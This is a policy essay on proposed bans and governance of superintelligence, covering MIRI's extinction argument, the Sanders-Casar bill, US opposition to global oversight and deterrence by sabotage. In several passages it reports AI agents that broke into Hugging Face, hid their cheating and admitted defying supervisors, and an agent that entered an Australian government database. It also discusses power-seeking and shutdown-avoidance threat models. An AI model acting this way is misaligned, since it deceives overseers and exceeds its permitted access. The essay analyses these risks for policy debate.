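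The main reason to expect a model to have the wrong goals is that developers do not write its goals directly. They adjust a large network until its behaviour scores well, and different goals can produce the same score. A model whose goal is to help people and a model whose goal is to score well will behave alike as long as helping is the best way to score well, but they will behave differently once the second model finds another way. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The incident shows that current training can produce misaligned behaviour, which makes the third claim harder to dismiss but does not show that a superintelligence would also be misaligned.

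The danger in the fourth claim arises because more energy and computing power would help a system achieve almost any goal, and being switched off would prevent it from achieving any. Bostrom's machine that turned the solar system into a calculator used people for their atoms, without any hostility toward them. Philosophers have challenged several steps in this argument, especially the inference from having goals to seeking power.

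MIRI concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". If new methods let researchers give an AI the goals they intended, the third claim would fail and this argument would no longer support a ban.

### Why irreversibility matters most

Not knowing how to build something safely does not usually justify banning it. Early aircraft designers did not know how to make flying safe, but engineers learned something from every crash.

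Suppose each attempt to build a superintelligence has a 90% chance of going well. People will almost certainly succeed within a few attempts if they can recover from failure and try again, but if the first failure is permanent, they have a 10% chance of losing everything on the first attempt. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, who called 10% over 20 years a reasonable figure to give governments. In 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was above 50%. Someone who accepts the lower figure can believe success is nine times as likely as extinction and still oppose the attempt, so the case for a ban doesn't depend on MIRI's much more pessimistic forecast.

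Irreversibility also explains why campaigners want the ban to cover everyone. If five developers each have an independent 90% chance of building superintelligence safely, there is a 41% chance that at least one fails (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). This argument assumes that the first safe superintelligence would not protect people from later ones. If it could, a careful developer might have a reason to finish first, though whoever owned that system would then have power over everyone else.

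The case for prohibition depends on the risk being existential, because humanity could not try again after extinction or a permanent loss of control to an AI. A "catastrophic" risk, as California defines it, is a reason for safety plans and fines. Governments regulate driving with speed limits and tests rather than banning it, even though road traffic kills more than a million people a year worldwide.

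A ban could also delay cures that a superintelligence might have found for some of the roughly 60 million people who die each year. Even if it could have saved all of them, a year's delay would mean 60 million deaths, while extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 60 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.7 percentage points. The delay might achieve that if it produced useful safety research, but not if nobody learned anything, so a ban needs a research programme to go with it.

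A permanent ban is harder to defend on these grounds, because what humanity loses by it grows every year, while the benefit of further research eventually runs out. If humanity's potential depends on superintelligence, an irrevocable ban would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. Concern about irreversible losses therefore supports both a ban now and letting later generations lift it.

### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

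In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supported the project.

Its early signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They also included political opponents such as Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump. More than 100,000 people later added their names. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign, although they had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which did not call for companies to stop building AI.

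The first condition reverses the usual burden of proof. Regulators normally have to show that a product is dangerous, but here the builders would have to persuade other scientists that theirs is safe. The statement does not specify how to measure a consensus or whose opinion counts. Many leading experts work for AI companies and have a financial interest in the answer. If near-unanimity were required, a few sceptics could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

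The second condition would apply even to a perfectly safe superintelligence. The statement's preamble lists economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity alongside extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could therefore sign because they do not want machines to take over most human work. This helps explain the variety of signatories, but it also makes their number poor evidence of how many people fear extinction.

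### ControlAI and the British bill

ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies legislators, wants to stop superintelligence from "being created by anyone, anywhere". It warns that such a system could arrive before 2030 and that no method exists to control one. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* defines the term as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Most definitions refer to intelligence rather than power, and a very intelligent system might still be locked in a secure building. A system more powerful than any nation is uncontrollable almost by definition, so ControlAI's warning depends mainly on whether anyone is likely to build one.

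The group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. It counts over 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters, including Viscount Camrose, a Conservative former minister for AI, and Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP. But these figures overstate the support for a ban. The campaign statement for British lawmakers warned that superintelligence would endanger national and global security, but it called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Mary Robinson's endorsement of the campaign likewise calls for an international agreement that "includes the risks of superintelligent AI", which could mean the kind of supervision she has long advocated.

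ControlAI's own bill goes further. The group drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and beyond, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, so this one may do more to test opinion than to change the law.

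In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in TIME on 23 September 2026, ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti wrote that governments should act "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (Miotti, 2026). Miotti was responding to a common hope that a frightening but limited accident will persuade governments to act in time. This hope has some basis, since the Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to change its safety rules, but it assumes that at least one more survivable failure will come before an irreversible one.

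### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, the day Altman and Amodei spoke to the Security Council. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, the act would make the ban permanent, pause advanced AI, and direct the United States to seek agreements to prevent superintelligence "from being developed anywhere in the world".

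The sponsors changed the definition of superintelligence between those dates. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would have covered AGI. The bill they introduced covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Its scope still depends heavily on whether "human" means an average adult or the best specialist in each field, because some existing models might outperform the average adult but not the specialists.

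A system also counts as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". This criterion depends only on what the system can do, so the ban would cover even a perfectly obedient AI if it could help its owner take power from everyone else.

Waiting for a system to meet either definition could be too late, so the bill also bans precursors. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" is one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. They include the ability to:

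- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- get around restrictions in order to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the listed traits, and "deploy" includes use inside a company. Otherwise, a company could reserve its strongest model for its own researchers and use it to build a superintelligence without releasing a product.

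The pause would apply to systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, the figure the EU uses to presume systemic risk. Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, above that level. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The list of traits would cover a small model with a dangerous ability, which the threshold would miss.

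The department would then control advanced AI at several stages. Stan reports that any company building or selling it would need a federal charter. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. Violators could in some cases face up to 20 years in prison.

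Several employees of AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Scholz said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". He thought a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future", though the bill would make the ban permanent.

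Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. It had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

### Would the bill outlaw existing AI?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would criminalize today's AI because of what later AI might do. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own statement, made when they introduced the bill, that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both abilities as banned traits. If the sponsors are right about current models, their bill would forbid anyone to possess those models.

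The penalties add to the problem because they cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A company might release a model in good faith and discover months later that users could get it to deceive people or help with a weapon. Prosecutors would then only have to show that the company had ignored an obvious risk. A literal reading of "deceive humans" could also cover a poker program that bluffs, although a court might decide that bluffing could not lead to superintelligence.

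Casar came closest to answering this when he said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. The bill would not pause a small program that reads X-rays, but it would pause the leading general-purpose models, which are the focus of Reason's argument. For those models, the "temporary" pause could last indefinitely, because the separate ban on precursors would still apply even if the new department finished its rules.

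The sponsors probably intended this, at least in part, since they cited current models' abilities as a reason for the bill. Someone who accepts MIRI's argument may think it right to forbid models that can already automate AI research. But a narrower bill could have punished companies for training such models and still given people who already had them time to shut them down or remove the dangerous ability. Reason's objection is therefore stronger against the bill's drafting than against its aim.

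### Four kinds of prohibition

The same campaigners often support several different measures, and their critics do not always say which one they are opposing.

| Kind | What it forbids | When it ends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | Never, unless legislators repeal it | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| Conditional ban | Developing superintelligence | When scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | 2025 Statement on Superintelligence |
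| Pause | Work on advanced AI, whether superintelligent or not | On a set date, or when new rules are ready | The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Using AI to design and build better AI | When people have better control of it | Casar's proposed "skinny bill" |

The permanent and conditional bans differ less than their names suggest. A later Congress could repeal a "permanent" law with a simple majority in each house and the president's signature, and a conditional ban could last forever if scientists never agreed. The conditions still matter because developers can learn from them what evidence they would need, whereas the permanent ban gives them no reason to look for it.

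A pause would cover weaker systems than the ban but would not last as long. The difference matters to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he said he could accept a temporary pause, perhaps for years, until people had better ideas about regulation and alignment. But he opposed the bill because it would impose a permanent ban on the United States alone.

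The conditions for ending a pause can have little to do with existential risk. In March 2026 Sanders proposed a moratorium on new data centres. The bill, which the U.S. Senate (2026) sent to its commerce committee, would stop construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) lists what that law should require. Two of these requirements, that data centres not raise consumers' electricity bills and that builders use union labour, could be met without making AI any safer.

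A ban on recursive self-improvement is the narrowest of the four. It would leave companies free to sell their current models and let human researchers keep improving them. Casar said in November that a "skinny bill" of this kind would be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republican votes. The Future of Life Institute has moved in a similar direction. In September its president, Aguirre, asked every country to halt "the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement" (*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). He also wanted licences for developers and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm.

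The narrow ban is appealing because it targets the stage when progress could become too fast for people to follow. Reason reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. At twice the speed, two years of progress takes one year. If each such advance doubled the speed again, the next two years' worth would take six months and the one after that three months, unless a shortage of chips or slow experiments limited the pace.

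The narrow ban has two weaknesses. Human researchers might still reach superintelligence later, and the ban would not prohibit them from building it. The limits of ordinary AI assistance are also hard to define. Engineers already use AI to write code, and banning all such help would disrupt most of the industry. A rule that allowed it would have to distinguish an AI that writes an engineer's program from one that decides which program to write.

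### Does a ban need global surveillance?

OpenAI objected in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take something like "a global surveillance regime". This is a serious problem for any ban that has to cover everyone. The phrase suggests governments reading the messages of every programmer in the world.

At present, a government could enforce a prohibition by monitoring hardware rather than people. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town uses. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. If inspectors can find large data centres to supervise them, as OpenAI proposed, they can also find them to enforce a ban.

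Bans do give developers more reason to hide their work. The Soviet Union joined the convention against biological weapons in the 1970s and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years. But a data centre that uses as much power as a town is difficult to disguise, unlike a germ laboratory, which can pass for a vaccine factory.

OpenAI's objection becomes stronger with time. OpenAI says the price of a given level of AI has fallen about 40-fold a year. If the number of chips needed fell as fast, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 2,500 next year, about 63 the year after and fewer than two a year later. By then, inspectors would have to search ordinary offices. This example is extreme, because the 40-fold figure measures price and not the number of chips, and a ban would slow the decline by stopping some of the research that causes it. But slowing it enough might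 mean restricting what scientists may study and publish. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict some research as well as chips.

Supporters could answer that even heavy surveillance is better than extinction, but a permanent regime that watches everyone could itself become an existential catastrophe. They have a stronger case if they defend a ban that relies on monitoring chips and treat it as a way to gain years in which researchers might learn how to build superintelligence safely.

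### A ban in one country

A national ban leaves developers in other countries free to continue until those countries agree to stop them. Roll Call reports that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to seek such an agreement. Responding to a separate suggestion that companies could set their own limits, Casar said that this "is not how this works in any other industry".

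Aguirre's plan gives individual countries more leverage. He wants each country to close its market to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A country without AI laboratories could do this, and a large market such as the EU could make reckless development less profitable everywhere. Closing markets would have little effect on a government that wanted superintelligence for its army.

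Trump rejected the idea of holding back, telling the UN that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If he is right that the winner could control it, stopping alone would give China the advantage. MIRI's argument implies that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first does not win anything, because the machine will not serve that country's interests any more than its rival's. If MIRI is right, an American halt would remove one of the most likely sources of disaster and give other governments more time to see that they should stop too.

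## The case for national control without a global authority

The United States government opposes both an international authority over AI and a worldwide ban on superintelligence. It wants each country to make its own rules, arguing that a global body would hold back useful technology and take decisions away from elected governments. President Trump also denies that AI threatens humanity's survival. Some other opponents of a global authority accept that threat but think a world body would be unnecessary, or more dangerous than AI. Better evidence of the threat might persuade people who share Trump's view, but it would not address the objections of opponents who already accept it.

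### The American position in September 2026

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that Trump blamed the warnings on people who once said global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Borenstein points out that the 2018 UN climate report Trump apparently had in mind made no such prediction.

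The comparison also omits that leaders of AI companies are now among those giving the warnings. Ten days earlier, Amodei had published an essay asking AI companies to slow down, and Altman had supported him. Roytburg (2026) writes in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Trump responded by calling the existential threat a "hoax" and saying that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president.

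Kratsios, his science adviser, was more careful at the Security Council the next day. According to ABC News, he said that worries about control did not justify a pause or a "new global governance structure", but he did not call them a hoax. In the US mission's text of his speech, quoted by the Center on International Cooperation, he says that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Someone could hold this position and still believe that AI might cause an existential catastrophe.

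Kratsios also rejected any globalist scheme to control "superintelligence", but he probably meant AI in general. Trump had just announced that American documents would use "super intelligence" for all AI because "artificial" made the technology sound fake, as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*.

The US policy was a year old. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes Kratsios rejecting "centralized control and global governance of AI" in September 2025. But the United States does not object to every agreement, since it has made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

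### Benefits, sovereignty and distrust of the UN

Kratsios (2026) gave a fuller explanation in New Delhi in February, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he called "a foundation for a future of abundance, abandoned and left unrealized". Countries that feared reactor accidents often burned coal instead, and coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors. He feared that a similar focus on "speculative risks" would protect established AI companies from competition and leave developing countries behind.

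The history of nuclear power is a fair warning against excessive caution, but it is weak evidence against an international authority. High costs, national regulators and local opposition did the most to slow reactor construction. The IAEA promotes civil nuclear power as well as inspecting it.

Kratsios's argument from sovereignty is harder to answer. He said AI governance must be local because it has to serve particular people, and that international efforts are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". An international authority may achieve little unless it can overrule governments, but that power would come at the expense of voters. He told the Security Council that Americans' representatives would make laws for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik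 küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

American officials hold that a country can be sovereign without building its own AI. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, prefers "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. In IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he argues against trying to control every layer of the supply chain at home. A country could therefore buy American chips and models and still count as sovereign.

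That country would still depend on its supplier. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a US policy of spreading American technologies, standards and governance models abroad. Foreign voters would have no more say over American standards than over UN ones, although their governments could choose another supplier.

The administration particularly distrusts the UN. In a 2025 statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States called UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive". The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, accused international bodies of promoting burdensome rules and letting Chinese companies influence standards for surveillance. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* instead criticizes the Security Council's permanent membership for still reflecting the world of 1945. Each permanent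 member can veto the Council's decisions. The veto would protect the United States from an authority it disliked, but China and Russia could also use it to stop the Council from acting against them.

### Rivalry with China

Trump says the United States is ahead of China "by a lot" and intends to stay there, ABC News reports. If both countries accepted and obeyed the same limits, America might keep its lead. But his advisers worry that American companies would comply with inspectors while Chinese projects evaded them.

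A lead could also make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country well ahead of its rivals would have time to slow down at the most dangerous stage, while a lead of only a few months would be too short. He thinks people could lose control of superintelligence, and his case for an American lead depends on the leader using its extra time for safety. Gold (2026) notes in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump wants to leave AI "exactly where it is", which does not suggest he plans to slow down later.

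The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN framework. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He also promoted open-source models and attacked "digital hegemony", so China may be more interested in weakening American control over technology than in restraining its own developers. American officials have reason to be sceptical, but they would have to discuss inspections with China to find out which ones it would accept.

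### Powers that governments already have

National governments already have considerable power over AI companies. Trump claims "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them. Roytburg reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. A government can delay a release without a new treaty, and it can act faster than an international body that needs many states' consent.

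But such power depends on the judgement of whoever holds it. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax is unlikely to use that power against a model that might escape, and could use it to punish a company he dislikes. Kratsios prefers to update existing rules for particular sectors and uses of AI. Those rules suit a model that diagnoses patients or approves loans, but they are a poor fit for an agent that breaks out of a company's computers during training, before anyone has chosen a use for it.

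### Does delay cost lives?

Accelerationists want AI to develop as fast as possible, and argue that slowing it would kill people. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made an early and influential statement of this view in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Andreessen would profit from light regulation because his firm invests in AI companies, but that does not make the argument wrong.

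Marc Andreessen's conclusion follows easily from his belief that AI poses no existential risk. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a "category error", because AI is code that people build, own and control. He thought the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI. His reason for dismissing extinction is weaker after July 2026, when agents that people had built and owned attacked Hugging Face, and for a time people did not control them. But those agents did not try to kill anyone, so the incident does not settle most of his disagreement with MIRI.

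If blocking a life-saving AI is murder, as Andreessen charged, then releasing an AI that kills people must be at least as bad. Choosing between the two would require comparing the likely deaths from each, as Bostrom did for people now alive. Andreessen did not need this comparison because he gave the danger no weight.

Delay would also do less harm if a rule applied only to the most powerful systems. Weaker AI could still help design drugs, and many people die because they do not receive treatments that already exist. Malaria still kills around 600,000 people a year, although doctors can usually cure it. A superintelligence might help deliver medicines as well as discover them, so delaying it could still do some harm.

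### Could a world authority become a tyranny?

An authority able to stop dangerous AI everywhere would have to find secret projects in any country and overcome any government that protected them. Someone who took over the authority could use the same powers to stay in charge. Kratsios said in New Delhi that centralisation in the name of safety makes "tyrannical control" more likely.

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that a totalitarian world government could last longer than past totalitarian states. Those states usually weakened when a leader died and a less committed successor took over, as happened in the Soviet Union after Stalin. Free countries nearby also undermined them by showing people a better life and taking in those who escaped, but a world government would have no neighbours. Advanced AI could make it even more durable, because a ruler with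 automated police would need fewer willing human helpers.

Caplan suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. He put the chance at 5% that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate fell to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decline, and rose to 25% if only one country remained. He admitted that these figures involved guesswork, but the 250-fold difference between the last two shows how much he thought the world's safety depended on having many governments.

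The investor Peter Thiel worries more about how such a government would gain support. In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he took technological dangers seriously but feared that constant talk of existential risk would lead people to accept a totalitarian world state. Douthat suggested that such a state would want to use software from Palantir, the data-analysis company Thiel co-founded.

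These arguments count heavily against a world government but much less against an inspectorate like the IAEA, which has no army. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A body that weak could not tyrannise the world, but it might not stop a determined government from building superintelligence either. Supporters of international control could reduce this problem by having an international body inspect and several independent governments enforce the rules. Anyone who wanted to misuse the system would then have to control more than one institution.

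National control can also end in tyranny. If Trump is right that whoever wins superintelligence wins, one government could become too strong for any other to resist, and Caplan's main protection against tyranny would disappear. In *Kratsios On AI*, an admiring commentary on Kratsios's 2025 speech, the Lexington Institute understood him to mean that America would lead the world in AI "in perpetuity". Such leadership need not be tyrannical, but other countries would have to trust every future American government to use its power well.

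### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think rival states could prevent this kind of dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They set out the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, and all three treat loss of control as a serious danger. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works as follows:

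1. A state begins a project that could produce superintelligence before its rivals do.
2. Rivals discover it through spies, hacking and satellite pictures of large data centres.
3. They conclude that the project threatens them whether it succeeds or fails. If the state controls its superintelligence, it could dominate them, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger.
4. They sabotage the project covertly, perhaps by corrupting its training. If that fails, they can attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.
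5. Because every government expects this response, none makes an open bid for superintelligence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe something like this situation already exists. They advise governments to make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres far from cities, and keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. They oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because China would see it and have reason to sabotage it.

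The plan suits people who distrust global institutions, since each state relies on its own spies and weapons. It also accounts for a motive that a treaty might not address, which is that a government that does not care about extinction may still refuse to let a rival become all-powerful.

Sabotage may be a weaker deterrent than nuclear retaliation. Suppose a government spends $100 billion on a project that would be worth $1 trillion to it. If it risks only the money, the attempt pays on average unless sabotage succeeds more than 90% of the time. In a nuclear war it would risk its cities, so even a small chance of retaliation might deter it. Sabotage can also fail to end a project. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them.

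Rivals might not know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that buildings and chips are poor guides to how advanced a project is, because a better training method can produce a sudden jump in capability. Rivals could therefore strike too late, or attack an ordinary commercial project by mistake. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that threats can deter even without precise red lines, as they did in the Cold War.

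AI agents that act on their own could also provoke a conflict by accident. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Security Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. If a similar agent entered a Chinese military laboratory, China might mistake an accident for American sabotage and retaliate. A strike on a data centre could then lead to the kind of war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

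Governments could reduce these dangers by showing each other what their projects are doing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI systems might inspect projects without exposing commercial secrets. Their alternative would then need some of the same inspections as a global authority, though two rival governments could arrange them without a permanent world body.

### Foreign developers and the pressure to race

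The Australian case also illustrates the main weakness of purely national control. Australia could regulate its own companies as strictly as it liked, but the agent belonged to an American company. Australia learned of the intrusion only months later, according to a headline in The News International. Bengio told the Security Council that loss of control is a danger that "none can contain alone".

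A powerful country has some influence over developers abroad because it can close its market to them, as Aguirre proposes, or refuse to sell them chips. The previous US administration's "diffusion framework" would have limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world, including India. Kratsios boasted in New Delhi that Trump had repealed it. The repeal made it easier for friendly countries to buy American technology, but the United States gave up a way to restrain foreign projects without a global institution. Most countries never had that option, because they do not make the chips.

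National governments also have reason to neglect safety if they fear losing a race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Taking more care slows a team down, so the one with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 − *s*.

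Suppose two equally capable teams choose a safety level of 0.9, and each cares only about winning without a disaster. Each has a 50% chance of finishing first, so its chance of a safe victory is 45%. If one team lowers its safety to 0.89, it is certain to finish first, and its chance of a safe victory rises to 89%. The other team can then do better by choosing 0.88. Each has a reason to keep undercutting the other until almost no safety is left, even though both would have preferred to stay at 0.9.

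The model also supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument. A team with a lead of 0.5 can choose a safety level just under 0.5 and still win, however reckless its rival is. With a lead slightly above 1, it could be completely safe. A moderate lead therefore helps, but in this example it still leaves a risk of about 50%. The numbers are illustrative, and real governments also care about what happens if the other side wins. If each would rather see its rival build a safe superintelligence than suffer a disaster, an agreement on safety could benefit both.

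Armstrong and his colleagues found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Two teams that know they are equally advanced have a strong reason to cut corners on safety, whereas a team that is unsure may be more careful. An international body that only published how advanced each country's AI was could therefore make a race more dangerous. To reduce the danger, governments would also have to agree on what level of safety each developer must reach before going further.

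## The case for a different account of AI's dangers

Supporters of an international authority, a ban or deterrence by sabotage disagree about who should stop a dangerous AI project, but most of them fear that a superintelligence will escape control and, within a short time, kill or disempower everyone. Some researchers think policy should not be based on this scenario. Critics of the AI industry say that companies are already hurting people and gathering too much power. Other scholars keep the term "existential risk" but expect the damage to build up over years. Many African governments worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

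### Present harms and corporate power

In March 2023 more than 2,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The letter cited a paper co-written by Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, but she and three co-authors rejected the letter. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, wrote that AI's harms are "real and present" and come from the acts of the people and companies that deploy it. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained of "fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

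Courts can deal with many present harms without deciding how intelligent AI is. If an employer's software rejects applicants because of their race, discrimination law already applies to the employer. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accuses Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing their products as superintelligent while lobbying for self-regulation, to avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

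Inspectors who looked only at large training runs would miss most of the software that makes decisions about people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, listed about 50 uses of programs that predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most rely on decades-old statistical techniques, they report in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Such programs can run on an ordinary laptop, so a compute threshold wouldn't cover them.

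Corporate power should be addressed through competition law, which can block mergers or break up monopolies. Safety inspectors would have no reason to examine a developer's market share. In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, Sarah Myers West warned that companies such as Google and Microsoft were poised to dominate the American market, and that talk of hypothetical risks distracts from enforcement.

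Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's November report on how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful because it might help competitors. Anthropic was about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. These facts are a good reason to give independent researchers access to the evidence, though they don't show that METR's estimate was wrong.

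The critique is weaker when it depends on AI being unimpressive. Gebru still describes the technology as "faulty, unreliable systems". In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that sceptics used to say they would worry once AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved major mathematical problems. All of this had happened by September 2026. A system can be both unreliable and powerful, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed.

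In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) avoids this weakness by accepting that the technology is extremely dangerous and objecting that companies deploy it without the public's consent. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out the data centres and AI weapons that exist now. Both arguments would hold even if MIRI were right about superintelligence.

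DAIR wants marginalised communities to help design technology and to be able to reject a harmful system even if it works. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares DAIR's research philosophy with MIRI's *The Problem* and Andreessen's techno-optimist manifesto, neither of which includes these aims. Oldenburg and Papyshev warn that some critics of AI see its harms as so deeply rooted that reform looks futile. That criticism doesn't apply well to DAIR, since a community can only reject a technology if its choices make a difference.

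### Who decides which future to protect?

In a related criticism of the scholars who defined existential risk, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach." This approach combines transhumanism, which values enhanced or artificial successors to humanity; total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest possible sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, which holds that effects on the distant future can outweigh almost everything else.

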